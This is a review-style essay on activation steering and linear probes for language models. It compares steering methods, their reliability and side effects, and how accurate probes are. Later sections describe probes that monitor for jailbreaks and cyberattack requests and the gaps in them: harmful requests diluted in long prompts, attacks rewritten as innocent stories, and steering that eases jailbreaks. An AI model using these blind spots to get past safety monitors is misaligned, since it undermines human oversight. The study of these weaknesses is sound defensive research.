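
A steering vector of length 4 at strength 2 adds a vector of length 8. That is 40% of the length of an activation of length 20, but only 8% for one of length 100. Reaching 40% for the longer activation would take a strength of 10. Mitra finds that Gemma tolerates less strength than Mistral, while Qwen tolerates more, and suspects that differences in activation length are the reason.

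A relative strength that suits one direction may not suit another, because a model can be more sensitive to some directions than to others. McKenzie and colleagues counted how often Llama-3.3-70B visibly restarted its answer while they steered it off topic. Restarts appeared in 7.4% of answers when they set the strength separately for each direction, but in at most 2.7% when they used one strength for all directions, because the same strength produced gibberish in some cases and was too weak in others.

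### Principal component or difference of means?

Vogel's script and the Dialz library both use a principal component by default, which can be quite different from a difference of means. Suppose four contrast pairs have the differences (2, 3), (2, −3), (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their mean is (2, 0), but they vary only in the second coordinate, so their first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean.

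Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of vector. They wrote 50 contrast pairs for each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, and steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at the middle layer. The cosine similarity between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Classifiers still gave the two sets of steered texts similar trait scores. The largest difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and eight of the ten differences were below a fifth, a common threshold for a negligible effect.

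The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of Vogel's rule. Venkatesh and Kurapath took the principal component of the activations themselves, while Vogel takes it from the differences between pairs. They also compared the two vectors only with each other, not with an unsteered model. For sentiment on Llama, the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions and still scored alike. Both may have worked, but two vectors that hardly affected sentiment would also have scored alike. The strength of the evidence is very low because it comes from one group, tests the method indirectly and has no baseline.

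Gadgil and colleagues chose difference of means for their own study because, by their reading of four earlier papers, other fixed vectors had not done better. That is a reasonable default. But on some models both methods may be poor choices next to a trained vector. Heyman and Vandeputte compared difference of means with a vector trained to imitate the effect of a prompt on the model's activations. They added both at the same layer and adjusted the strength until the texts were equally coherent:

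| Model | Trait score, difference of means | Trait score, trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 73.5 |

Training made a large difference on both Llama models but a negligible one on Qwen at this level of coherence. When Qwen's text was required to be as coherent as it was with a steering prompt, the trained vector did better on Qwen too, 50.5 to 34.8.

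### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many different vectors can have the same effect on a model, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine which vector is the right one. This is called non-identifiability. By their argument, a vector that makes a model more honest isn't necessarily the model's "honesty direction", though people often treat it as one.

The argument starts from an approximation. For small strengths, the change in the model's output scores is roughly a·Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. Now suppose some vector u has no effect on the scores, so Ju = 0. Then

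J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of u would serve equally well, so there are infinitely many such vectors. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the clean happiness vector was (2, 0) and the one contaminated by length was (2, 1). If the later layers ignored the second coordinate, nobody could tell the two apart by reading the model's output.

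To test whether real models have many such ignored directions, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to v, and the trait scores barely changed. But these vectors had length one, and v may have been much longer, in which case the addition was too small to matter. In a separate test, they made the added vector as long as v and measured the model's output scores. On Qwen, adding it shifted these scores about as much as steering with v had (40.9 against 43.7 for formality). So the model's outputs changed, even if the texts seemed equally formal.

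They also estimated that Llama's activations use only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. They based this on 200 prompts, so if they took one activation from each, they could not have found more than 200 dimensions. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the unused dimensions are the ones that the later layers ignore.

The experiments therefore do not show that large numbers of vectors are truly interchangeable. The weaker conclusion, that successful steering does not prove a concept has a unique direction, does not depend on this. Heyman and Vandeputte reached a similar view from different evidence. Two of their methods closely reproduced a prompt's effect on the model's activations, but the vectors the methods learned were not very similar.

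This lack of uniqueness matters to anyone who finds a vector that changes honesty and then uses it to explain how the model represents honesty, though not to someone who only wants a more polite chatbot. It also means that two teams' different vectors for the same concept may both work. Mitra adds that requiring vectors to be sparse, or testing them in many settings, restores uniqueness, but Venkatesh and Kurapath list such remedies as untested.

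### Number of contrast pairs

Mitra started with 16 pairs and "got garbage results". Results became much more consistent with 32 to 64 pairs and hardly improved beyond 128, so Mitra settled on 50 to 100. The guide gives no scores for these sizes.

Basic statistics predicts these diminishing returns. If the pairs are independent, the random error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number. Going from 16 pairs to 64 halves the error, but going from 64 to 128 cuts the remaining error by only 29%. This calculation doesn't single out 50 to 100 pairs, because the right number depends on how much the pairs differ from one another, which varies between concepts.

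Researchers have used very different numbers of pairs to build steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath used 50 per trait, Hundia and colleagues used 300 for multiple-choice questions and 128 for open-ended ones, and Nguyen and colleagues used about 700. These are the settings they chose, so they don't show how using fewer pairs would have changed the results. A proper test would build vectors from 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 pairs, redraw the pairs several times at each size, and plot the steering effect on new prompts.

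For some concepts, more pairs may not help much. Robertson and colleagues built 500 difference vectors for each concept, from five pairs of instructions and 100 questions. The vectors for some concepts all pointed in roughly the same direction, but for others the direction changed from one question to the next, so the average was a poor compromise however precisely it was measured. Concepts with more of this disagreement tended to take longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and to reach lower best scores (−0.46). Someone with a weak vector could check for this disagreement before writing more pairs.

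Mitra also advises that the prompts in a pair differ in only one property. Any other difference can end up in the vector too, as length did in the first section's happiness example. Researchers often can't remove every other difference, so they balance the remaining ones across the pairs. In Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice data, the answer showing the behaviour is "A" in about half the pairs and "B" in the rest. The two answers in each pair still have different letters, but these differences cancel in the average.

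Individual pairs still contain the extra difference after balancing. Nguyen and colleagues found that the answer format split their difference vectors into two clusters unrelated to the behaviour. A mean can cancel such a split, but a principal component may capture it as the largest source of variation. Users of Vogel's method therefore have more reason to follow Mitra's advice than users of difference of means do.

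### Persistence

Mitra noticed that "steering effects fade after ~300-500 tokens", and that in a conversation they disappear by the fifth or sixth turn. The proposed cause is that the model's own earlier output pulls it back towards its normal behaviour. Mitra suggests adding the vector again at later positions.

The rule leaves out where the user adds the vector. If the user adds it only to the prompt, each new token is unsteered, so some fading would be unsurprising. Fading would be more interesting if the user had added the vector at every new token.

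McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, while steering every new token towards an unrelated topic such as body positions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and gave a better answer with the steering still on. This happened in 3.8% of its 4,877 answers, and in under 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers.

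The study also partly tests Mitra's explanation by giving the steered model an opening that was already on topic and letting it continue. If reading sensible text were enough to bring the model back, these continuations should have been as good as the ones after a natural restart, but they showed only about half the improvement. So the model's own recent text seems to help it resist steering, but something else contributes as well.

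These results don't show that steering normally fades after a few hundred tokens. McKenzie and colleagues steered towards irrelevant topics, at strengths chosen to spoil most first attempts, and counted only explicit restarts. Steering a model to be formal creates no obvious mistake for it to correct. Some of the steering's effect also remained after the recovery, since the corrected answer about probability still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

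Testing Mitra's rule would be fairly easy. A researcher could have a model write 1,000-token answers with and without steering, split them into 100-token blocks, and have a judge score each block without knowing its position. The effect in a block is the steered score minus the unsteered score, which corrects for drift that occurs without steering. The rule predicts a much smaller effect after token 500 than in the first block, and the researcher could define "much smaller" in advance as less than half. The researcher could also run the test once with the vector added only to the prompt and once with it added at every token, to see whether reapplying it keeps the effect from fading.

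## Does steering work as reliably as its demonstrations suggest?

Steering vectors work less reliably than their demonstrations suggest. A vector that shifts behaviour in the intended direction on average often shifts individual answers the opposite way. Several steering methods that did well on the models they were first tested on have failed on others. When the goal is to make a model write about a concept, a good prompt usually balances effect and damage better than steering does, although steering has uses that prompting doesn't.

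### From one prompt to many

Vogel's answer about the green sky shows that her honesty vector changed one reply from one model. Tests show that steering effects do not reliably carry over to other prompts. The evidence grade for this is high for multiple-choice questions, where separate groups have found frequent failures on Llama and Qwen models. Researchers have run far fewer such tests on open-ended answers.

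Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine the variation between individual prompts closely. They made difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions, and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour:

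preference = score of the desired answer − score of the other answer

They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If a vector works, the preference should rise steadily with strength. The size of the effect varied widely from question to question for every behaviour, and for several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" was the desired answer, so that the letters would cancel out of the vector. The models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between behaviours. So balancing the answers, as Hundia and colleagues also did, doesn't remove the letters' influence on the results.

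Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors that worked well on ordinary prompts mostly still worked, though usually less well, when they added instructions for or against the behaviour. The vectors tended to transfer worse when the added instructions changed how the model behaved without steering. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

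Changing how the training prompts are written does not seem to make steering reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a short paper from the same project as Braun's thesis, compared seven ways of writing them for 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some versions included the answer, some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some gave five worked examples. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But steering moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

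Vogel suspected that her own contrast pairs could be better worded. These results suggest that rewording would make only a modest difference, at least for multiple-choice questions on this model. More examples probably wouldn't have helped much either. Braun and colleagues used 250 for each vector and found that vectors made from different random draws of 200 to 500 examples were almost identical.

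### How a positive average hides failures

An invented case with six contrast pairs shows how this can happen. Two pairs have the difference (6, 8), two have (6, −8), one has (−3, 4) and one has (−3, −4). The second coordinates cancel, so the mean difference, and therefore the steering vector v, is (3, 0). Suppose that steering changes the preference on each question by the distance v covers along that question's own difference, d:

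effect = v·d / ‖d‖

For (6, 8), which has length 10, the effect is (3 × 6 + 0 × 8) / 10 = 1.8, and (6, −8) gives the same result. For (−3, 4), which has length 5, the effect is −9/5 = −1.8, and (−3, −4) gives the same result. Steering therefore improves four answers by 1.8 and worsens two by 1.8, for an average change of +0.6. Someone who demonstrates the vector on one random question has a two-in-three chance of seeing it work.

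The individual differences point in different directions, which is a warning sign. The cosine similarity between v and d is 0.6 for four pairs and −0.6 for the other two. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours whose differences were more closely aligned had larger steering effects and fewer reversed answers. They found the same for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were well separated along the line through their means, as measured by d′.

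Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, checked similar measures on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positives + total variance of the negatives)

The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across individual models. It was still 0.74 with differences between datasets or between layers removed. In tests on artificial activations with a known "true" direction, a higher ratio went with a vector closer to that direction.

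This makes the ratio a useful check, but it leaves about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained. Bhattarai and Alhanai also predicted the average effect instead of the share of reversed answers, and they didn't test whether improving the separation improves steering. Braun argues in the thesis that the method is the underlying problem because a single direction is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. That would explain why rewording the prompts helps so little, although the correlations don't prove it.

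### From one model to others

Researchers often introduce a steering method with results from a few models, and readers assume it will work on the rest. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for three well-known methods (DoLa, function vectors and task vectors) on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their results contradict the assumption for all three methods.

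DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activation into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, then favours tokens whose probability has grown by the largest factor between the two. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a final probability of 50% and "Canberra" 40%, while at the earlier layer they had 40% and 10%. The probability of "Sydney" has grown by a factor of 1.25 and that of "Canberra" by a factor of 4, so DoLa chooses "Canberra".

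The original DoLa study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. On the 7-billion-parameter version, DoLa raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 26% to 32%. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on nine other models. Only Pythia-6.9B improved on this measure, by three points, and it lost three points on a second test of factual accuracy. Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39% on TruthfulQA. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original study had left out a normalisation step, and that this omission had raised another of Llama's scores from 52% to 64%.

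DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across the layers. Da Silva and colleagues found instead that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then jumped at the same point. Comparing the final layer with an earlier one therefore gave little information about which answer was right.

Function vectors and task vectors are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model will usually continue with "slow". A vector that captures this task should let the model give opposites without seeing any examples.

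To make a function vector, researchers look for the attention heads that matter most for the task. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers give the model scrambled examples, replace one head's output with its average output on proper examples, and measure how far the correct answer recovers. They then add up the average outputs of the most useful heads. A task vector is simply the whole activation at one layer after the model has read some examples. One formula covers both:

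h′ = b·h + a·v

A function vector has b = 1, so it is added to the activation, while a task vector has b = 0, so it replaces the activation.

Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy when steered with its accuracy when given five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

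| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, after a search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination, and the search also covered the strength and the number of heads. Function vectors did especially badly at translating out of English in many models. They rely on the idea that a few heads carry each task, but on one Mistral model the vector for capital cities needed 128 heads before it worked and kept improving up to 512. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models tested with 13 billion parameters or more, but their performance depended heavily on the layer. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no clear pattern behind the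 failures.

The evidence grade is moderate because one group ran nearly all these tests. The verdict may not apply to vectors made from contrast pairs. For those vectors, Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen (rank correlation 0.77). A demonstration on one model is therefore some evidence about which behaviours will steer well on another, but users still need to find the right layer and strength for the new model.

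### Steering against prompting

The evidence supports the belief that steering can do what prompting cannot, but only for some tasks. The main limit is that prompting remains very hard to beat at putting a concept into ordinary text. The grade for that comparison is moderate because the largest tests all used Gemma 2 models.

Wu and colleagues compared the two in *AXBENCH* using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model ten everyday instructions for each concept and tried to make it bring the concept into its answers. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

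score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues chose each vector's strength on half the instructions and scored it on the other half. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. At layer 20, the average scores were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
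|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| First principal component | 0.083 | 0.128 |

Prompting scored more than three times as high as difference of means on both models. The low scores for principal components are also evidence against Vogel's rule that one component is enough. This test is indirect too, because Wu and colleagues took the component from the positive examples alone.

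The sparse autoencoders' score may understate how well they can steer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels for their features were often poor, so some vectors may not have matched the concept being tested. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and relabel the features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. But LoRA scored only 0.641 and 0.602 in the same setting, well below prompting on the larger model.

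The strongest reply came from Heyman and Vandeputte, who examined how a prompt changes a model's activations. They found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token from the activation itself:

h′ = h + a·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

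The weights w, the constant c and the vector v are all learned by training the steered model to imitate a prompted one. The best version, A-PSR, steers at every layer. It scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, ahead of prompting on both. It also beat prompting at producing personas such as "sycophantic" on two Llama models and one Qwen model when both methods produced equally coherent text. The gain was about one point out of 100 on the Llama models and 12 points on Qwen.

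These wins depend on what the benchmark measures. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including A-PSR, on the same two Gemma models, and combined 11 measures of damage to language, ability and safety. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage. The table gives part of their results for Gemma-2-2B, with gains and losses on two-point scales. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when they switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones.

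| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt does, but its answers are less relevant. Someone who badly wants the concept in every answer might accept that. Difference of means, the method in many tutorials, does worse than the prompt in every column.

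The comparison between prompting and steering is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the two methods overlap. A-PSR learns from successful prompts, so it needs a prompt that already works. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, changing a single token's activation can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. *AXBENCH* and the tests by Yang and colleagues also favour concepts that are easy to put into words.

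Steering has a more distinct role when users want to adjust an effect gradually, because they can strengthen, weaken or reverse a vector, while a prompt has no comparable control. Users can also combine steering with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas, on four models. Using one of their single-layer vectors alongside the prompt raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points over the prompt alone, with a small loss of coherence on most of the models. Researchers can also use steering to disturb a model's internals without changing its input text, as McKenzie and colleagues did to study how models recover.

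Another argument for steering is that users can sometimes override a prompt with their own text. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering withstood attacks that defeated prompts. The benchmark comparisons above didn't test resistance to such attacks, so their rankings may not apply to a developer whose main concern is hostile users.

### Side effects on general ability

In *AXBENCH*, every steering method made answers less relevant as the strength increased. The effect on knowledge and reasoning is harder to predict. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that steers only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering for compassion did little harm, but steering for honesty lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 points. Neutral tokens fell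 on the "dishonest" side, so the method changed answers that needed no correction.

The damage also varies by subject. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge arguments by their logical form, regardless of whether the content is believable. The steering sharply reduced accuracy on factual questions but often did less harm to formal logic. That makes sense for a vector that suppresses content, but testing only logic would have missed most of the damage.

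Some methods do better. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them, and it largely preserved accuracy on a set of standard tests, except on a small Qwen model, which lost accuracy over part of the range of angles. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that the vector affected other concepts as well as its target.

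Steering one behaviour can change another even when their vectors point in different directions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others on three models. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects. In some cases, steering towards behaviour A could increase behaviour B, while steering towards B reduced A.

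Very strong steering can also look successful when the model has stopped producing usable answers. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a study of sycophancy, Mistral-7B wrote mostly readable text at strengths from −2.5 to 2.5, but at strengths of 6 and above, at least 80% of its answers were empty or stuck in loops. A model in that state may score low on sycophancy only because its answers have no content.

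Standard tests can also miss safety problems. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering can make models easier to jailbreak while barely changing their scores on knowledge tests.

### Recovery in mid-answer

Steering can also fail because the model corrects itself, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did in experiments by McKenzie and colleagues. The model may detect the disturbance in its activations, or it may simply respond to the off-topic text it has already written. To test the simpler explanation, the researchers had an unsteered copy of the model continue off-topic openings taken from steered answers.

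The unsteered copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart without the model detecting any steering. Continued steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful.

Prompting can strengthen this resistance. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and return to the topic if necessary, the share of steered answers that recovered rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. They had less success fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. The model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer.

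They also found 26 sparse autoencoder features that seem to contribute to recovery. Switching these off reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off randomly chosen similar features didn't reduce it. Only some of the 26 features respond to off-topic text, so the researchers don't claim to have found a dedicated error detector.

Recovery could protect a model against an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could equally weaken a vector that a developer adds to keep the model honest, since the model can't distinguish the two. How serious the second effect would be is not yet known, because McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics. They also can't tell whether Llama-3.3-70B recovers more often because of its size, its architecture or its training. Most steering studies use small models, so if size is the reason, their results will make steering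 look more reliable than it is on large ones.

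## Which rules about probes hold up?

Of five common rules about probes, only the rule that a linear probe is often enough holds up, and only within limits. Tests contradict the rules that high probe accuracy shows the model uses a concept, that sparse autoencoder features make better probes, and that a user can steer at any layer a probe can read. The model's equations don't support the fifth rule, that linear methods are justified because the residual stream is linear.

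| Rule | Verdict | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| High probe accuracy shows that the model uses the concept | Contradicted | Moderate |
| A linear probe is enough | Supported within limits: true for many short texts, false for long ones if the probe averages over all tokens | Moderate |
| Sparse autoencoder features make better probes | Contradicted, for concepts chosen in advance | Moderate |
| If a layer can be read, it can be steered | Contradicted | Low |
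| The residual stream is linear, so reading and adding directions is justified | Contradicted | Not needed, because the equations settle it |

### High accuracy

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect the probe's own learning more than anything the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that label each word's part of speech and proposed a way to check for this. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Because these labels don't depend on grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

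selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes answer a yes-or-no question, so that guessing would score 50%. The first gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, a selectivity of 5 points. The second gets 85% and 55%, a selectivity of 30 points. The first probe can learn almost any labelling, so its 95% is weak evidence about the activations. The second is better evidence despite its lower accuracy, because it can hardly learn arbitrary labels, so most of its success must come from something in the activations that correlates with the real property.

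Hewitt and Liang found almost as large a contrast on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with at least one layer of units between input and output.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

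These figures refute the simplest form of the rule. A probe recovered randomly assigned labels from ELMo's representations with 92.8% accuracy, even though ELMo can't have been using those labels.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

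Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single random label, so pure memorising is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored about 94% on real labels and 74% on random ones. That gap of about 20 points made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show where a probe's accuracy came from, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, interprets it the same way.

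Researchers can design a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen-2.5-7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

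Even a very selective probe shows only that a property is decodable, which is the lowest rung of the causal ladder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables among the field's unsolved problems.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) compares what a probe can detect in a model with what the model does. In its test messages, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. The final sentence is the same in both cases, and only the clause before it shows which they want. In six models from four families, a linear probe identified the intention with 100% accuracy on wordings it had not seen in training, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Three of the models still offered feedback to 35–43%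 of the people who wanted praise.

A more direct causal test uses a second pair of intentions, in which the sender describes a difficulty and wants either sympathy or a solution. Probes detect this intention with 71–86% accuracy, against 57% for counting words. But when Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5 along the learned direction, their replies changed no more than they did with random directions of the same length. This result doesn't support inferring a causal role from the probe's accuracy, though the models might still use the intention at another layer or along another direction. The grade is moderate because these interventions come from a single researcher.

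### Linear and richer probes

The usual argument for linear probes is that a more powerful probe might solve the task by itself. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) makes this argument and supports it by also testing non-linear probes, which were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about what the models encode.

In several recent comparisons, MLP probes did only slightly better than linear probes, or did worse. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions to tell true answers from false ones, then tested them on other styles of writing. An MLP raised AUROC by only 0.037 on average over a linear probe, and the difference was within the margin of error in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. On the style furthest from the textbooks,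 the best choice was a plain difference of means, which beat the trained linear probe by 0.070. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard MLP did worse than a standard linear probe and transferred less well from one model to another.

A harder test is distribution shift, where a probe is used on text that differs from its training text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained linear probes for harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them to models derived from those. The probes ranked requests about as well as before, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But the cut-off score for calling a request harmful did not carry over from one dataset to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42%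 of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

More complex probes don't necessarily generalize better to new data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to estimate how well language learners write. Both linear probes and MLPs failed on essay collections they weren't trained on.

Calling a probe "linear" also leaves open how its scores for individual tokens are combined into one verdict on the whole text. The simplest method is to average them, but this can miss a short harmful request in a long document. Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens score +5 each and every harmless token scores −1. In a 20-token prompt with ten harmless tokens, the average is (50 − 10)/20 = +2, and the probe flags it. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, and the probe misses the same request. If the probe instead takes the highest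 average over any ten consecutive tokens, both prompts score +5.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on both short prompts and long ones, which had a harmful request before, after or among whole code repositories. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and the version in the table below also passes every activation through an MLP first. The overall error is a weighted average that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

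| Probe | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The first two rows show the same kind of linear probe with different ways of combining the scores. The second caught nearly all the long attacks, so averaging caused most of the first probe's misses. But the second also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The richer probes' main advantage was catching attacks with fewer false alarms.

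Kramár and colleagues also fixed the ordinary attention probe by training it on long prompts. This cut its misses to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. Attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories were hard to catch without many false alarms. The linear probe that uses the highest running average missed only 14% of them, but the probes with an overall error below 3% missed about 23% to 51%, and the ten-token attention probe in the table missed 42%.

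Anthropic still uses a linear probe but has changed how it is trained. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens during training and give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the verdict. When they removed these changes, performance dropped sharply. In their production system, the linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separately trained classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of attempts no tester found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions. These results are good evidence that a linear probe is useful, but they don't show that it would be enough alone, because the second stage makes the final decision.

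This rule's grade is moderate because several groups agree that linear probes do well on short texts, but the detailed comparison on long texts comes from one company and covers one model.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The argument for probing with a sparse autoencoder's features is that if each feature stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up spurious patterns in the training data. It should therefore work better when examples are scarce or the text is unfamiliar.

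In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and MLPs, improves test scores. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with sparse autoencoder probes included, and compared the test scores of the two picks. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

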